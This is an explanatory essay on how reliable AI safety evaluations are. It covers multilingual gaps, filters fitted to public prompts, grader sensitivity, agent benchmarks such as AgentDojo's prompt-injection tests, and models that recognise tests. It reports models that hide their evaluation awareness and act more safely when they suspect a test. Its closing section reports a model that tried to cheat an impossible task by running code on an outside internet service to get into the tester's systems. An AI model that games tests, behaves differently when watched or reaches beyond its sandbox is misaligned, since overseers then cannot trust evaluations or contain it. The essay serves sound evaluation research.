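Translating a test item changes its wording but not its request. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English but gave five to eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. With only 75 prompts, the true rate in English could be as high as about 4%. In Naphade's larger sample, most models did slightly worse outside English, though both DeepSeek models did slightly better. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 in English to about 0.49 in Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese.

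Some failures in other languages are also easy to misgrade. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij and Chua, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which national AI safety institutes tested two models in ten languages. In several languages, the models opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. A grader that looked mainly for warnings could pass such an answer.

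### Filters that did well on public prompts

Many companies screen requests with a safety filter, a separate and usually smaller model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate filter on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. Nine filters had published results for both sets. In 19 of the 36 possible pairs, the filter that did better on the public prompts also did better on the new ones, which is about what chance would produce.

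These accuracy figures exaggerate the problem for some filters because the two sets contained different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a filter that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one. Young's overall totals let us estimate the share of harmful prompts that each filter caught.

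| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | About 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | About 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | About 82% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | About 59% | 47–55% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | About 33% | 24–32% |
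| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | About 22% | 19–27% |

The three strongest filters did get much worse. The two weakest in the table caught few harmful prompts in either set, and most of their apparent decline came from the mixture of prompts.

The most accurate filter on the new prompts was LlamaGuard-3-1B, which had ranked sixth on the public ones. If the new prompts had only been harder, the filters that led on the public prompts should have stayed ahead. Their advantage was probably specific to the public prompts, either because they had trained on those prompts or because their developers had tuned them to that style. Young acknowledges that the study can't distinguish between these explanations. The new prompts are also a small set of Young's own, in styles Young expected to get past filters.

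In a more extreme example from *GuardNet* (2026), a widely used filter got a perfect score on a test set that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 prompts that were new to it. *GuardNet* attributes this to the filter having memorised test items. But the two sets may also have contained different kinds of prompt, and a filter built for one kind could miss the other without having memorised anything. The paper also presents a rival filter, so the comparison involves a conflict of interest.

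### Changing the grader instead of the prompts

A model's safety score can change even when its answers stay the same. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) ran 13 downloadable models on the prompts from five public test suites, then graded the answers with all five suites' grading methods. On one suite's prompts, that suite's own grader rated about 97% of answers unsafe, while another suite's grader rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe. Switching graders generally changed a model's score more than switching prompts did, though with 13 models the difference is only borderline significant.

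The highest- and lowest-ranked models mostly kept their places. Gemma 2 was among the three safest in every combination that distinguished between models, while a model specialised for finance ranged across nine positions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found the same pattern among six models after changing only the wording of the grader's instructions. For items about copyright, these changes moved the share of answers judged harmful by up to 39.6 percentage points. GAO had similarly concluded that NCAP scores identified the most dangerous cars but hardly distinguished the rest.

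Rankings from tests of AI agents differ even more. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 recent models on four suites and found no agreement between the rankings. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm, a suite of harmful tasks, where it failed 74% of items. It was the safest on AgentDojo, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads, though it still failed 40%. The suites measure different things, so their rankings can differ without any suite being wrong. Within AgentDojo, the rankings were similar across four simulated workplaces.

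Small groups of models can also produce patterns by chance. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that among seven models, those that did better on one suite tended to do worse on another, but this correlation of −0.64 disappeared when the sample grew to 18 models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimates that about 59% of the variation across five models and four suites came from how particular models did on particular suites. The reliability of an average across the four suites could have been anywhere from zero to 0.88, where 1 is the maximum. That range is too wide for the average to guide a decision about releasing a model.

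Testing for rare failures takes far more items than most suites have. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), 138 items are enough to double the evidence for safety when the failure happens about once in 100 requests. For a failure that happens once in 10,000, the same gain takes 13,862 items, but current public suites have at most about 2,100. Even with enough items, the result applies to other wordings only if testers have checked that the model behaves the same way on them.

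### Failures that models share

If AI models share a weakness, models from different developers should fail on the same new items. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested ten models that rarely failed on the original items in public test suites. The models failed on most of the reworded versions of those items.

Deniz and colleagues found a similar pattern in privacy. On average, models revealed confidential details on 93.9% of one type of item but only 14.9% of another. GPT-5 and the much smaller Phi-4 both failed more than 90% of the first type.

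Young's filters also tended to miss the same prompts. At least seven of the ten filters were wrong on each of 291 prompts. Given their individual error rates, only about 140 such prompts would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Some excess is normal because some prompts are difficult for every filter. Whatever the reason, an attacker can use one of these prompts to get past most of the filters.

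Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all failed every AgentDojo item. The three models had no failures on InjecAgent, which tests for the same kind of attack, so they may not share the striking weakness that the AgentDojo result suggests. Li and colleagues argue that the result is real because rankings were consistent across AgentDojo's workplaces. That check wouldn't detect a scoring or set-up error that affected all the workplaces, so someone should repeat the test before relying on the result.

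Other evidence points to differences between systems that buyers could use. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 filters in eight fields, such as finance, education and social media, and found that different filters were strong in different fields. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that testers could get past the safeguards of every system they tried, but that protection varied between companies. The time they needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The systems shared a weakness, as most cars did in 2012, but to widely different degrees.

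### Models that recognise a test

A steel pillar bends the same way in a laboratory as on a road, but an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that it is probably being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Keeping the test items secret doesn't prevent it, because a model can recognise an artificial situation it has never seen before.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the US policy institute IAPS, cites results from the system card (safety report) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. But it disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who relied on what the model wrote would therefore have greatly underestimated how often it could recognise an evaluation.

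The 80% figure measures how often the model recognised a test, not how often it behaved differently as a result. A model that called every conversation a test would score 100%, so to interpret the figure we would also need to know how often the model mistakes ordinary use for a test.

Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are better evidence of how that awareness affects its behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes such experiments at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Removing the awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour. The rate of awareness had risen from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained by trial and reward.

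*SayDo* (2026) examined models that controlled simulated robots. In hazardous tasks where researchers could read the model's reasoning, they found signs that it suspected a test in 19% of single-exchange episodes and 6% of episodes in which it controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. An obviously dangerous task could both look like a test and be easier to refuse, so suspicion may not have caused the difference. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test, guessed that it was expected to follow an unsafe instruction, and followed it.

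If suspicion caused the whole difference, its effect on the score would depend on how common it was. A model that suspected a test in 20% of episodes would act unsafely in 36% of all episodes (0.2 × 24% + 0.8 × 39%), close to the 39% expected in real use. If it suspected a test in 80% of episodes, the measured rate would be only 27%. Rankings could also change, because if two models were equally dangerous, the one better at recognising tests would look safer.

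Good test scores are weaker evidence of safety when a model may suspect it is being watched, because it then has more reason to behave well. A failure is still strong evidence of a problem. Apollo Research (2026) expects test awareness to become a bigger problem, since more capable models will probably be better at hiding it.

Safety training could make test scores a worse guide to how a model behaves outside the test. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that training on scenarios that resemble tests might teach a model to recognise tests. Anthropic's copied scenarios did resemble tests. If the warning is right, training on them could lower the failure rate both by improving the model's behaviour and by helping it recognise the tests in which it should behave well.

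Researchers also need to separate the effect of being tested from the effect of being observed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) describes an experiment in six languages that does this. In two of its conditions, the model is told that its responses are being recorded, but only one calls the recording a safety review. Any difference in behaviour between these two conditions would come from the mention of a review.

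### What incident records lack

Researchers have checked crash ratings against death records, but no published study has shown whether AI models with better safety scores cause less harm in use. Li and colleagues examined 40 test suites for AI agents and found that nobody had validated the results against records of real incidents.

Public databases collect AI incidents, mostly from news reports and other public accounts. Researchers can use them to find out what to test, much as IIHS used its case reviews. Deniz and colleagues, for example, based new safety prompts on incidents documented in the AIAAIC database. Incident records can suggest tests even if they are incomplete, but comparing products requires a complete record. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses statistics on publicly recorded incidents in its risk analysis and notes that both the evidence and the records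 are still accumulating.

State laws are beginning to require reports from the developers themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says it will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws focus on extreme events. California's definition includes losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury, but a chatbot that approved the overnight rice would not normally trigger a report. The reports may reveal a dangerous new kind of failure, but they won't show how often ordinary failures happen.

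Incident databases also don't record how often each model is used. Suppose a database has 30 reports about one model and 10 about another. If people use the first model ten times as much, the second has more than three times as many reports per use. Crash researchers have usage counts, but AI developers rarely publish comparable figures. Publicity also distorts the number of reports, since a famous chatbot's mistakes are more likely to reach the news.

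Investigators can examine the wreck after a car crash, but after an AI incident they often have only a screenshot. In principle, they could learn more from a model than from a wreck, because they can run the model again. That requires the exact version of the model, its system prompt and the whole conversation, which usually only the companies that ran it have. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine whether auditing, monitoring and investigating AI systems will become harder. Introducing that report in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, UK AISI says the quality of such oversight will matter more as models take on longer tasks with less supervision.

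AI incident databases also lack an agreed scale for severity, so an embarrassing answer and a death may each count as one incident. Trauma doctors and crash researchers share the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which lets them grade a broken leg in Sweden and one in Maryland the same way. Yu and colleagues point to that scale, and to a similar one for software vulnerabilities, as models for AI safety tests. A scale for AI would also have to cover harms that doctors don't grade, such as fraud and lost privacy.

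### A test that reached a live system

In 2026, a test in Britain revealed a danger that its score was not designed to measure. UK AISI was testing a model's skill at cyberattacks, but an error in the set-up had made the task impossible. The model tried to cheat by writing code and running it on an outside service on the open internet to get into the institute's own testing systems. The attempt set off a security alert but, the institute reports, did no damage and leaked no information.

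A score for that task could have recorded only that the model failed to solve it. That would have been accurate, but it would have left out the more important fact that the model had acted outside the test environment, which the institute learned from its security alert.

One incident can't show how often models do this. UK AISI has built a monitor to detect cheating across its tests and refined it several times to reduce false alarms. The institute treats the monitor's counts as a minimum because it may miss some attempts.
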